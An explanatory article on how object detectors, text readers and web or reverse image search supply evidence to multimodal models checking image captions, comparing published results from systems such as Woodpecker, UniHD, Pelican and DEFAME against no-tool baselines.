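# Using external tools and retrieved evidence to check what multimodal models say about images

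## How tool evidence reaches a multimodal model

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and a user can give any of them a photograph with a caption and ask whether the caption is true. The model may answer from the picture alone, but developers can also have a separate program find the objects in the picture, transcribe the writing on a sign or look for earlier copies on the web. The results go into the model's input beside the image. Tool evidence is the output of a program run on the image, and retrieved evidence is the pages, snippets and pictures that a search finds. Early systems of this kind looked for hallucinations, meaning statements that conflict with the image or with established fact. They include Woodpecker (2023) and UniHD, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented in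 *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models*. Newer systems check news photographs and social media posts.

Suppose a photograph circulates with the caption "three bicycles outside Lyon station, May 2026". The file measures 3,840 by 2,160 pixels. Three bicycles lean on a railing, and a sign hangs over a door behind them. A small shape in the distance, at the right edge, might be a fourth bicycle.

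### What the model sees

Models take in a picture in patches, each of which becomes a token, the unit on which a language model works. Claude models use patches of 28 by 28 pixels, according to *Vision*, Anthropic's developer guide to image input, and OpenAI's recent models use patches of 32 by 32. The software may shrink the picture before dividing it into patches. Claude models older than version 4.7 would receive the bicycle photograph at 1,456 by 819 pixels, and newer ones at 2,576 by 1,449. If the distant shape is 60 pixels wide in the file, the older models get it at 23 pixels, less than the width of one patch, and the newer ones at 40. OpenAI's gpt-6-astra would take the photograph at full size by default, so the loss of detail depends a good deal on the model and its settings.

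Other losses come later. *CountQA* (Tamarapalli, Grover and colleagues, 2025), a counting test built on the authors' own photographs, points to the vision encoder, the component that turns pixels into numbers. The encoder is usually trained to match whole images to captions, which rewards the gist of a scene over its details. Compressing the encoder's output for the language model then probably discards some of the exact positions that separate one object from its neighbor. *Visual Funnel* (2025) describes the same bottleneck, in which a fixed number of tokens has to hold the whole picture and small objects lose the most detail.

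Describing an image in text can help a model more than raising the image's resolution. In *VisRes Bench* (2025), a set of visual puzzles, increasing the image size from 512 to 2,048 pixels a side raised GPT-5's accuracy from 42.8% to 49.0% on the middle level of difficulty. When the researchers wrote these puzzles out as text, with entries like "3 blue globes", accuracy was 85.0%, compared with 50.0% from the images. This is perhaps the best argument for tool evidence, since a detector's list also describes the picture in text. However, a detector's list may contain mistakes, which the written puzzles did not.

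Models count less accurately when there are more objects to count. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models. On photographs of 2 to 10 objects, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number 92.2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 74.4% of the time. On photographs of 8 to 80 objects, no model did better than 52% when it answered directly. In crowded scenes, models mostly undercount. *GeoScope* (2026), which used aerial and satellite pictures, found that the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B was within 15% of the truth for up to five objects and as much as 57% short above 160.

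A good model can therefore count three bicycles at a railing easily, but it has more trouble with the shape at the edge. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a small object as one covering 1,024 pixels or fewer, which is also the area of a single OpenAI patch. On the paper's four-option questions, GPT-5.2 scored 58.97%, the best of 15 models, while people scored 82.50%. OpenAI has since released several newer models.

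Multimodal models can have trouble reading text in images. OpenAI warns developers about small text, rotated text and non-Latin alphabets, and Anthropic says heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read.

A model's built-in knowledge ends with its training data, and anything later has to come from the prompt or a search. Better image perception would therefore not help a model check the date "May 2026". It also can't use the date that a camera writes into the file, because neither company's models receive that metadata.

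### Two questions about one caption

Checking a caption involves checking whether the text matches the image and whether the image and text together match the world. A caption that mentions three bicycles may match the number in the photograph but still give the wrong year or city. Researchers call such a picture an out-of-context image, meaning a genuine photograph with a false account of who, what, where or when.

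Chen and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between claims that conflict with the image and claims that conflict with known facts. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) divides the field into manipulation classification, out-of-context detection and fact verification. Manipulation, where the picture is edited or synthetic, requires another tool, an authenticity detector that works from the pixels. Anthropic tells developers not to rely on Claude to detect manipulated images.

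For the second question, *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) gives a compact formula. A system learns a function

f(I, T, Eᴵ, Eᵀ) → ŷ

where I is the image, T the text, Eᴵ the evidence found by searching with the image, Eᵀ the evidence found by searching with the text, and ŷ the verdict, 0 for truthful and 1 for misinformation. It is worth keeping the two bodies of evidence apart. A search for the words "bicycles Lyon station May 2026" returns pages about bicycles and Lyon, whether or not they have anything to do with this photograph. A search with the photograph returns pages that carried it, whatever caption they gave it.

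### From caption to verdict

Most systems follow roughly the same sequence. The model first splits the text into claims, single statements that can be true or false. Here there are four: the picture shows three bicycles, they stand outside a station, the station is Lyon's, and the date is May 2026. For each claim, the model then picks a tool by writing a query for it, or writes "none" if the tool can't help. It writes the word "bicycle" for the object detector to check the bicycle claim, a question about the sign for the text reader to check the station claim, and a search query to check the date. After the tools run, a script pastes their output into the prompt as text, next to the image and the list of claims. Finally, the model returns a verdict on each claim with its reasons.

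The verdicts a model can choose from affect its answer. UniHD allows two, hallucinatory or not. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), the report on an open competition, has four: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting or cherry-picked. If a model has only two options and its search finds nothing about May 2026, for example, it has to guess.

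Some systems skip steps, such as the one in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2026), which runs the same two searches on every claim and calls the model once, at an average cost of $0.013. For the text search, it splits a prepared store of web pages into segments of 2,048 characters, finds the 20 closest to the claim and keeps seven of them to reduce repetition. For the image search, Google Lens returns up to 30 pages. The system fetches their text, drops any page published after the claim so that the evidence doesn't include hindsight, and keeps the first nine. Each source gets a number, which the model must cite. The model receives the photograph in a prompt that averages about 11,000 tokens.

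### What each form of evidence keeps and loses

For the bicycle photograph, three common tools might return the following.

| Tool | Invented output | Can settle | Cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector, given "bicycle" | bicycle [0.082, 0.521, 0.271, 0.864], score 0.83; bicycle [0.253, 0.514, 0.448, 0.871], score 0.79; bicycle [0.480, 0.530, 0.662, 0.852], score 0.71; bicycle [0.934, 0.611, 0.950, 0.630], score 0.34 | Roughly how many bicycles, and where in the frame | Station, city, date |
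| Text reader | "GARE DE LYON" [0.412, 0.121, 0.633, 0.184] | The letters on the sign | Whether the sign belongs to the building; date |
| Reverse image search | A full copy on a page titled "À vélo dans Paris", dated September 12, 2019 | That the photograph is older than May 2026, if the page's date is sound | Number of bicycles |

The detector is open-set, meaning it takes object names as text and returns matching boxes with confidence scores. Four numbers give the left, top, right and bottom edges of each box as fractions of the image's width and height. The object count depends on the cut-off someone sets for the scores. A cut-off of 0.5 gives three bicycles, while 0.3 gives four. The worked examples in UniHD's prompt list labels and boxes without scores, so a model that gets evidence in this form cannot tell a confident detection from a doubtful one. The evidence also omits color, action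 and any object the detector wasn't asked to find.

Transcribed text doesn't show where the words appeared in the image, so they could come from a sign over a station door or an advertisement on a passing bus. The Gare de Lyon is in Paris, but a model that only matches words will find "Lyon" in both the caption and the transcript and accept the claim. Strict matching can instead lead a model to reject a true caption because of one transcription error, since UniHD's prompt, for example, treats a single differing letter as a conflict.

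A crop, an enlarged piece of the photograph, keeps the pixels and leaves the model to interpret them. In *GeoScope*, crops of 256 pixels enlarged threefold kept Qwen3-VL-8B within 21% of the true count for up to 160 objects. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (Liu, 2026), a Gemini model transcribing drawings of large grids missed horizontal lines more often than vertical ones. Reading the same upright drawing twice, with crops to settle disagreements, gave 57 exact transcriptions out of 96, and using a rotated copy for the second reading raised that to 86. The rotated copy presumably helped because the model made mistakes in different places on it, and any tool whose errors differ from the model's own should help for the same reason.

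Cropping removes context, however, and Anthropic cautions against losing context just to enlarge some text. Cropping also can't give a model a skill it lacks. Jia and colleagues let models zoom, place numbered tags on objects and gray out the ones they had already counted. The tags raised accuracy on photographs of 2 to 10 objects for four of the nine models, but the gain was statistically significant for only one.

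Web evidence can be a search snippet, a full page or a segment of a page. A snippet, the line or two under a search result, takes up little space but often lacks its date or the sentence that qualified it. A full page includes both but is longer, and when a program cuts it into segments, the photograph's caption and the article's date may end up in different ones. Many pages can't be retrieved at all. Ullrich and Drchal got no content from many of their image-search results, most notably Facebook and Instagram posts, because those sites block automated reading.

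Ullrich and Drchal withhold retrieved images from the model because they fear it will confuse them with the picture being checked. The model gets only the page's text and a note that the page carried a similar image, so it can't compare the two images directly or check how similar they are.

Image search services differ in what they count as a match. The sample output for a carnival photograph in Google Cloud's *Detect Web entities and pages* has separate lists of full copies, partial copies, web pages with their titles, and visually similar images. It also includes a "best guess" label, "rio carnival 2019 dancers", which a careless reader could mistake for confirmation of the event and year. TinEye, an image search engine, reduces each picture to a compact fingerprint and compares fingerprints. It finds cropped, recolored and resized copies, but not other photographs of the same objects.

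The dates also need care, because TinEye reports when its crawler first found a picture, which may be long after anyone took or posted it. In TinEye's own example, the oldest match for a photograph from July 2008 dates from October 2009. A copy from 2019 therefore refutes a date of May 2026, but a first sighting in June 2026 would not confirm that date, and neither would an empty result. Google's *Learn more about an image* describes a similar feature, which shows when Google may first have seen a picture or one like it, and warns that credits and other metadata can be altered.

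Together, the three outputs indicate that the caption is right about the bicycles, with some doubt about the shape at the edge, and wrong about the date. The sign and the page title both point to Paris, but recognizing that they agree requires some outside knowledge.

### How researchers score a checker

To find out what the evidence adds, researchers compare a system with its no-tool baseline, the same model judging the same claims without any evidence. Three measures recur. Let TP be the number of false claims that the checker flags, FP the number of true claims it flags by mistake, and FN the number of false claims it lets through. Then

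Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall)

Suppose a checker reviews 100 captions, 20 of which are false. It flags 25, and 15 of those are false. Its precision is 15/25, or 0.60, its recall is 15/20, or 0.75, and its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.67. Its F1 for recognizing true captions is 0.90. Some studies average the two F1 scores and call the result macro-F1, which here is 0.78 when calculated from the unrounded scores.

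A high F1 can mean very little when most claims have the same label. Ullrich and Drchal note that 95% of the training claims in the AVerImaTeC collection are refuted. A program that labelled every training claim refuted would have an F1 of 0.97 on the refuted class.

### How evidence fails

Evidence can be wrong, as when the detector labels a pushchair as a bicycle. It can be missing, as when Ullrich and Drchal used Google Lens on older claims or graphic pictures and often got no results. It can also be irrelevant, such as a page about a different row of bicycles at a different station. The model can ignore evidence, as in a case Chen and colleagues show where GPT-4V, an early multimodal model from OpenAI, received correct evidence from a tool but kept its original answer. Someone can also plant evidence, for instance by posting the photograph on a new page with a false caption and a date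 that supports it, where later searches can find it.

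## Comparisons with and without object detectors and text readers

The first comparisons with a no-tool baseline used claims that a detector can check from the image alone, such as whether it contains a dog or what color a hat is. How much the detector helps depends heavily on how good the model already was and on which mistakes the detector introduces in place of the model's.

### Woodpecker

*Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) corrects a multimodal model's description of a picture in five stages. First, GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model that reads only text, picks out the main objects, such as "man" and "hat" from a sentence about a man in a black hat. Second, it writes questions about the objects' attributes, such as the hat's color, and *Woodpecker* adds a standard question about whether each object is present and how many there are. Third, Grounding DINO, an open-set object detector,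 answers the questions about presence and number, and BLIP-2, a model trained to answer questions about images, answers the rest. Fourth, the answers are turned into statements like "There is no hat". Finally, GPT-3.5-turbo rewrites the description to agree with the statements, changing as little as it can, and adds each object's coordinates. It never receives the picture, so it can't detect the object detector's errors.

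To measure the effect, Yin and colleagues used POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. They asked six questions about each of 50 photographs, and the right answer was yes for half of the 300 questions. They repeated this in each of three settings, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random setting draws them at random, the popular setting uses objects that are common in the whole collection, and the adversarial setting uses objects that often appear alongside those in the photograph, such as a fork when there is a plate. Recall on POPE is the share of present objects that the model confirms.

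LLaVA, an open model from 2023, did well in the random setting without help, so it had much less to gain from correction than the other three models. Before correction, it confirmed 126 of the 150 objects that were present and wrongly said yes to 18 absent ones. Correction reduced these false alarms to 5, but also reduced the number of correctly confirmed objects to 118. The net gain was five correct answers in 300, so accuracy rose only from 86.0% to 87.7%.

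| Model, random setting | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 86.0% | 87.7% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| Otter | 72.3% | 86.7% | 91.3% | 78.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 62.0% | 86.3% | 94.7% | 78.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.7% | 85.3% | 34.7% | 77.3% |

The four models' recall ranged from 35% to 95% before correction and from 77% to 79% after. It looks as though the corrected answers came mostly from the detector, so its limits replaced the models' own. In another experiment that supports this, Yin and colleagues replaced the multimodal model with a dummy that answers yes to everything, and the full pipeline still got 79.2% of the answers right on MME, a broader set of yes-or-no questions. Adding only the detector improved the dummy's results on presence and counting, and adding only BLIP-2 improved its results on color.

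If the detector does set the limit, correction helps only models that score below a certain accuracy without it. Half of the POPE questions have the answer yes, so accuracy is the average of recall and the share of absent objects that the model correctly denies. For the corrected LLaVA, that is (78.7 + 96.7) / 2 = 87.7%, so a model that scored 90% on these questions without help would probably have done worse after correction. Correction had more room to help in the adversarial setting, where it reduced LLaVA's false alarms from 57 to 24. Accuracy there rose from 73.3% to 80.7%, even though the corrected model confirmed 11 fewer real objects.

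The detector may not be the only cause of the missed objects, however. *CutPaste&Find* (2025) reran Woodpecker with GPT-4o as the language model and phrased every question as a statement that the object was there. Recall was 92.0% in the random setting, 88.0% in the popular and 91.3% in the adversarial. The phrasing can't explain much of the improvement, because mPLUG-Owl had already said yes to 142 of the 150 present objects in the original random test, and correction reduced that to 117 (78%). The original language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, may have handled the evidence badly, or the new sample of photographs may have been easier. The 78% is therefore better read as the limit of one pipeline than as the recall of Grounding DINO.

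Relations between objects were much harder for Woodpecker. R-Bench tests claims such as whether one thing is beside or on top of another. The GPT-4o version of Woodpecker in *CutPaste&Find* answered 55.0% of R-Bench questions about whole images correctly and 56.7% of those about marked objects, not much better than guessing. The original version was similarly weak on position in MME, where each category has a maximum score of 200. It raised LLaVA's score by 65 points on counting and 77 on color, but by less than 2 on position. Yin and colleagues suspect that BLIP-2 is poor at judging positions and that the language model has trouble working them out from box coordinates.

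### UniHD and the value of examples

In UniHD, the 2024 system from Chen and colleagues, the multimodal model that gives the final verdict still has access to the image. The system follows the usual sequence of claims, queries, tools and verdict, and runs its tools in parallel. Grounding DINO detects objects, MAERec reads text in the scene, and a Google search supplies facts. The model that gives the verdict, either GPT-4V or an early version of Gemini, also answers questions about attributes.

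Chen and colleagues also built the test set, MHaluBench. It contains 200 image captions and 200 answers to questions about images, all from older open models, along with 220 pictures that image generators made from text prompts. Three annotators judged the claims and agreed closely. The experiments used the claims extracted for the benchmark, so errors in splitting responses into claims don't affect the scores.

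The study has two baselines without tools, one with instructions only and one with two worked examples in the prompt. These are the macro-F1 scores on single claims.

| Task and model | Instructions only | Two examples | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about images, GPT-4V | 75.0 | 79.1 | 81.6 |
| Text about images, Gemini | 62.3 | 74.7 | 77.4 |
| Generated images, GPT-4V | 75.5 | 80.7 | 85.8 |
| Generated images, Gemini | 53.0 | 71.6 | 75.4 |

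On text about images, the two examples added 4.1 points for GPT-4V and 12.5 for Gemini, and the tools added about 2.6 more for each. The examples therefore produced most of Gemini's 15-point gain, though comparing Gemini with tools to Gemini with instructions alone could make the tools seem responsible for all of it. On generated images, GPT-4V gained about as much from the tools as from the examples.

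As in Woodpecker, the tools made the checker reject more claims. GPT-4V caught 85.3% of the hallucinated claims about images with tools, up from 80.0% with examples alone, but the share of accurate claims it accepted fell from 78.4% to 77.7%. This is a better tradeoff than LLaVA's on POPE, perhaps because GPT-4V could compare the detector's output with the image.

The tools helped most with scene text and facts. They hardly helped with attributes, as one would expect, since the "tool" for attributes was the model itself. Asking GPT-4V for the color of a uniform and then giving it that answer as evidence adds no outside information.

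Chen and colleagues illustrate two ways the system can fail. In one example, a tool returned wrong evidence and GPT-4V accepted it. In the other, described earlier, GPT-4V received correct evidence but kept its wrong answer. One example of each isn't enough to tell how common these failures are. A prompt that tells the model to rely more on its tools should reduce the second kind of failure but increase the first.

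### What a model can gain with no tool

Like giving a model examples, making it describe the image in writing before it judges anything can improve its results without a tool. Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) tried this in *MJ1* with a multimodal judge, a model that compares two responses to the same request and picks the better one. They reason that a model attends less to the image as its own text gets longer, so a verdict at the end of a long answer may depend little on the image.

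The judge first describes each image, then lists the claims in each response, checks them against its descriptions, goes through a set of criteria, and scores both responses from 1 to 10. Kumar and colleagues gave a prompt prescribing this order to Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model, with no extra training and no external tool. On 500 comparisons of edited images, its accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 62.4% with free-form reasoning. On 500 comparisons that called for visual reasoning, the prompt raised accuracy from 53.4% to 55.1%, a difference of eight or nine answers that could easily be chance.

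The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the written observations, because the longer prompt also adds criteria and a checking step. Its numbers also can't be compared directly with UniHD's, because choosing between two responses is a different task from judging a claim. Still, the longer prompt alone added up to 3.8 points, and UniHD's tools added 2.6 on text about images. A fair test of a detector should therefore give the no-tool baseline the same steps, including describing the image in the model's own words.

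Training the judge made a much bigger difference. After training on examples from a pool of about 70,000, it reached 77.0% on the full benchmark, compared with 58.5% for the untrained model and 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Part of its training reward depended on choosing the same response after the two swapped places, which discourages favoring whichever comes first.

### Pelican's checking programs

Woodpecker asks its questions separately, which makes it hard to check a claim about one particular dog among several. Sahu, Sikka and Divakaran (2024), in *Pelican*, had a language model write a small program for the purpose. Suppose the claim is that a brown dog stands on the right and a black dog on the left. Pelican breaks it into steps:

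1. Check that there are dogs in the picture, and that one is on the right and one on the left.
2. Store the dog on the right under the name dog_right, and the other under dog_left.
3. Check that dog_right is brown and that dog_left is black.

For each step, the language model writes Python code that calls the visual tools. To check a color, for example, the code can crop the right-hand dog from the picture and send the crop, with a question about it, to LLaVA-v1.6, a multimodal model from 2024. Each new piece of code can use the earlier answers. The language model then reviews all the answers, decides whether the claim is correct, and rewrites it if necessary.

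The programs work from a table of the objects in the picture. Two detectors, YOLO and Grounding DINO, fill in the table. YOLO detects only a fixed list of object types. Grounding DINO can look for any named object but tends to report things that aren't there, so LLaVA-v1.6 confirms its detections.

Object names helped most with questions about position. When Sahu and colleagues removed the names from the version that corrects LLaVA-v1.5, its score on the position questions in MME fell from 122 to 98. When they also stopped passing answers from one step to the next, the color score fell from 160 to 70.

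Pelican's corrections raised mPLUG-Owl, the weakest of five models, from 248 to 611 points out of 800 on the four MME categories, and LLaVA-v1.6, the strongest, from 678 to 715. LLaVA-v1.6 gained 40 points on position and 17 on counting, but lost 10 on presence (195 to 185) and 10 on color (190 to 180), where it had made almost no mistakes. The presence scores converged, as Woodpecker's recall did. Four of the five models started at 95, 150, 175 and 185 and all ended at 175, so the correction made the best of those four worse.

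GPT-4 graded answers to the 96 open questions in MMHal-Bench. With Pelican, the share of answers containing a hallucination fell from 74% to 50% for mPLUG-Owl but only from 41% to 38%, or about three answers, for LLaVA-v1.6. LLaVA-v1.6's average grade dropped from 3.24 to 3.04 out of 6. Pelican outputs a corrected claim instead of a new answer to the question, which Sahu and colleagues think makes its output somewhat less relevant.

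Many of the remaining errors came from the tools. The detectors missed very small objects and objects in unusual surroundings. Detection also depended on wording. Grounding DINO could find a "bath towel", but the language model sometimes shortened the phrase to "towel", and the detector then found nothing. When the tools' results conflicted, Pelican sometimes reached the wrong verdict.

### Asking the detector four times

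If changing a single word in a query can change a detector's output, it makes sense to try more than one wording. In *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) give a detector four versions of each query. For a bicycle, these are "bicycle", "a photo of bicycle", "an image containing bicycle" and "bicycle in the scene". If the image contains a bicycle, all four should score well and mark the same part of the image. A patch of background that matches one wording is less likely to match the others.

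For each query the method keeps the box with the highest score. It links two boxes if the area they share is at least half of the area they cover together, and then finds the largest group of linked boxes. The final score S comes from

A = average of the four highest scores

B = ρ × u × d

S = √(A × B)

where ρ is the share of the queries whose boxes are in the group and u is the average overlap within the group, set to 1/4 if the group has only one box. The last term, d, measures how clearly each query's best box beats its second best, and a tie gives 0.5.

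Suppose A is 0.40 and d is 0.6 for the bicycle photograph. If three of the four boxes are on the bicycle at the left, with an average overlap of 0.8, then B is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.36 and S is 0.38. If the four boxes are in four different places, B is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.04 and S is 0.12. S could be this low even when every box is right, because the picture has several bicycles and each query might return a box around a different one. Ren and colleagues list repeated, small and partly hidden objects among the method's weaknesses.

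The score adjusts the model's answer without replacing it. Let m be the model's own preference for yes over no, positive when it leans toward yes. The adjusted preference is

m′ = m + λ(S − τ)

where τ is a neutral score and λ sets how much the detector counts. A confident model can therefore overrule a doubtful detector, which was impossible in Woodpecker.

Even so, the method made a good model, LLaVA-1.5, worse on easy questions. Its score on POPE questions from three image collections fell from 90.33% to 88.54% in the random setting. The break-even point in Woodpecker would predict this loss, although the detector and most of the pictures were different. LLaVA-1.5 rose from 84.76% to 86.57% in the popular setting and from 79.91% to 83.08% in the adversarial setting, where two weaker models, mPLUG-Owl2 and MiniGPT-4, each gained more than 12 points.

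On one of the adversarial collections, LLaVA-1.5 answered 77.7% of questions correctly without a detector, 80.2% with a single query, and 82.0% with the full method, so the single query accounted for more than half of the gain. Ren and colleagues also varied λ on the same questions. With λ set to 2, the method corrected 240 wrong answers but changed 109 right answers to wrong ones. Raising λ to 5 lowered recall from 84.9% to 72.1% because the detector's misses then counted for more.

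The method also deletes doubtful objects from free descriptions. It reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that mention an absent object from 49.4% to 32.8%. Because shorter descriptions have fewer errors, Ren and colleagues also tried deleting the same number of objects at random, which reduced the share to 43.4%. About a third of the improvement could therefore have come from deletion alone. The check added 0.37 seconds per picture to the 2.36 seconds LLaVA-1.5 took to write a description.

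### Do the gains persist in newer models?

Recent research on detector-based correction tests older models. Ren and colleagues (2026) tested three models, all released in 2023. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026), which uses a verifier to correct objects while the model is still writing, tests LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Shikra, released in 2023 and 2024. Neither paper shows whether a detector would improve a current commercial model.

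Older results suggest that tools help less when a model is already good. In Woodpecker and in the work by Ren and colleagues, models that started with better scores in the random setting gained less, and Pelican shows roughly the same pattern. UniHD is an exception. Its tools helped GPT-4V as much as they helped the weaker Gemini, and more on generated images. Those tools included a web search, which can supply facts that aren't visible in the image, whereas a detector mostly repeats work that a good model can already do.

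*ToolSciVer* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on newer models. It used small open models from the Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4 families to check claims about the tables, charts and figures in scientific papers. One tool reads the text in a table and returns the row or column the model specifies. Another converts a chart into a list of labels and values, and a third enlarges part of a figure. The model can call them up to five times, or answer directly.

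Each model was tested without tools, with tools it had not been trained to use, and after training with those tools. The training rewarded correct verdicts and penalized failed or unnecessary tool calls. Accuracy was measured on two sets of claims, SciVer and MuSciClaims.

| Model | SciVer: no tools | Untrained tools | Trained | MuSciClaims: no tools | Untrained tools | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
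| Qwen3.5-4B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 81.2% | 61.0% | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.8% | 66.8% | 80.0% | 70.5% | 77.2% | 78.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 66.4% | 65.6% | 72.9% | 65.4% | 69.9% | 76.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 67.4% | 60.0% | 76.4% | 68.9% | 67.7% | 74.9% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 73.9% | 65.9% | 76.5% | 73.7% | 68.9% | 74.3% |

Access to the tools without training lowered accuracy on SciVer for four of the five models, by as much as eight points, and did not change it for the fifth. On MuSciClaims, it helped three models and hurt two. Zhou and colleagues checked whether the evidence needed for a claim ever appeared in Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning or tool output. For tables, it appeared 93% of the time without tools, 87% with tools but no training, and 98% after training. This suggests that an untrained model sometimes requests the wrong row of a table and misses evidence it would have found by looking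 at the whole table, which may partly explain the lower accuracy.

The gains after training are large, but they can't all be attributed to the tools. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same 3,010 claims without tools, and training clearly improved more than tool use. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the images with a written statement of the relevant evidence and removed the tools, the trained version of Qwen3.5-4B judged 71.7% of claims correctly, compared with 60.3% for the original. The choice of tools also seems to matter less than the training. A rival system with other tools, trained on the same claims, reached 84.4% on SciVer with Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 80.0% for ToolSciVer. The chart tool also relies on a stronger multimodal model, so some of the improvement may come from that model's skill at reading charts.

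Zhou and colleagues also tested larger commercial models, but only without tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79.4% on MuSciClaims, slightly higher than any of the small models scored after training. On SciVer it scored 70.5% and GPT-5.4 only 62.9%, so a tool could help them too. But if a tool misreads a label in a dense table, the error goes into the prompt as evidence, and Zhou and colleagues warn that training can't fully make up for such errors.

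A developer can also use the detector during training, which keeps its mistakes out of the prompt. In *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025) train a model to give coordinates for the objects it mentions in its reasoning. A detector and a second program outline each object, and the model earns a reward if its point falls inside the outline. This reward counts only when the final answer is good enough, so detector errors can't push the model toward a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues report that without this check, models drifted back during training to fluent answers with little basis in the image.

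A detector could probably still help current models at answer time in crowded scenes, since none of the nine models tested by Jia and colleagues counted the objects exactly in more than 52% of them. But exact counts are hard for a detector too. If it found each object 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would find all ten objects in only 60% of pictures containing ten. If it found each object 78% of the time, it would find all ten in about 8%.

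## Comparisons with and without web and reverse image search

An object detector can count the bicycles in a photograph, but it can't tell when or where someone took it. *SAFE-MR* (2026), a paper on rumor detection, gives the example of a genuine flood photograph whose caption names the wrong place and date. The pixels are the same whether the caption is true or false, so a program that uses only the pixels must give the same answer in both cases. An authenticity detector would correctly find no editing but miss the false caption. For this reason, *Fact or Fake?* (2026) treats the image and its text as a single unit to check. According to *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), out-of-context images are now the largest category of visual misinformation that professional fact-checkers handle.

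A model given an image and its caption can detect a visible conflict, such as snow in a picture supposedly taken in July. If there is no visible conflict, the model has to rely on having seen the picture in training or on a reverse image search that finds earlier copies with their dates and sources. Some claims take more than one fact to refute. *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* gives the example of a post that falsely claimed a photograph showed a Muslim congresswoman at an Al Qaeda training camp. The search results dated the photograph to 1978, and the politician the post seemed to mean was born in 1982. Search results can also mislead, because many pages only repeat the claim, and several may share a single source.

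### DEFAME's stages and tools

*DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2025) gave four tools to GPT-4o, a multimodal model that OpenAI released in 2024. Web search returns the top three pages for a text query, and image search returns up to three pages with pictures that match a text query. Reverse image search returns up to three pages that contain the picture being checked. GeoCLIP estimates which countries a picture could come from. For a photograph captioned as Istanbul in the 1960s, it gave Turkey 26%, Albania 22% and Bulgaria 18%.

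DEFAME works in six stages:

1. Plan. GPT-4o reads the claim, chooses tools and writes the queries.
2. Execute. The software runs the tools and downloads the pages with their pictures. It leaves out pages published after the claim, major fact-checking sites, and sites that block automated reading.
3. Summarize. GPT-4o condenses each useful result into a running report.
4. Develop. It reasons step by step about what the evidence implies and notes any gaps.
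5. Judge. It chooses a verdict. If the verdict is "not enough information", the process returns to the first stage, for up to three rounds in all.
6. Justify. It writes a short explanation with links.

One test photograph carries the caption "Slovakian Prime Minister Robert Fico being dragged into a car after being shot". The shooting took place on May 15, 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's training data ends. Without tools, GPT-4o rejected the claim on the grounds that no credible source had reported such an incident. DEFAME found articles from CNN, Vatican News and Al Jazeera that confirmed the shooting and what followed. GeoCLIP suggested Poland or the Czech Republic as the location, but DEFAME didn't treat this as a contradiction and accepted the claim. This was sensible, since several news reports about a named event should count for more than a guess from the scenery. However, this single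 case doesn't show how often DEFAME discounts a wrong tool result.

Checking a captioned image this way took about four minutes and cost $0.13. Without tools, GPT-4o took nine seconds and cost less than a cent.

### Why search helped more with new claims

Braun and colleagues used two no-tool baselines, GPT-4o answering directly and GPT-4o reasoning step by step. Three of their collections of claims are most useful here:

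- VERITE has 1,001 captioned images. In 338 the caption is true, in 338 someone has changed the caption of a real image, and in 325 a true caption accompanies an unrelated image. *VERITE* (2023) introduced the collection with "modality balancing", which pairs the same images and captions both truthfully and falsely, so that a program can't score well from the text alone.
- MOCHEG has text claims from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact. Braun and colleagues used 1,689 of them.
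- ClaimReview2024+ has 300 claims, 140 of them with images. Fact-checkers published their verdicts between November 2023 and January 2025, after GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends.

DEFAME scored 69.7% on the new claims in ClaimReview2024+, compared with 31.4% for GPT-4o reasoning step by step. The gap was much smaller on VERITE, where DEFAME scored 83.9% and GPT-4o 80.0% at telling true captions from false ones. These scores are averages of three runs. Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2024) reported the same pattern in an earlier preprint, with 67.0% against 36.6% on the new claims and 84.5% against 79.7% on VERITE.

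The most likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4o learned fact-checkers' verdicts on VERITE's claims during training. The claims date from 2001 to January 2023, and verdicts on many of them were published before GPT-4o's training data ended. DEFAME's searches excluded the sites that published those verdicts. The no-tool baseline on VERITE therefore does not really measure performance without evidence.

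The choice of labels also widened the gap on new claims. ClaimReview2024+ has four labels, and GPT-4o often answered "not enough information". That is a reasonable answer about an event it has no information about, but it is the correct label for only 21 of the 300 claims. Labelling every claim "refuted" would score 43%, more than GPT-4o scored with or without step-by-step reasoning. Part of DEFAME's gain thus comes from giving answers where GPT-4o abstained, which is useful but different from correcting wrong answers.

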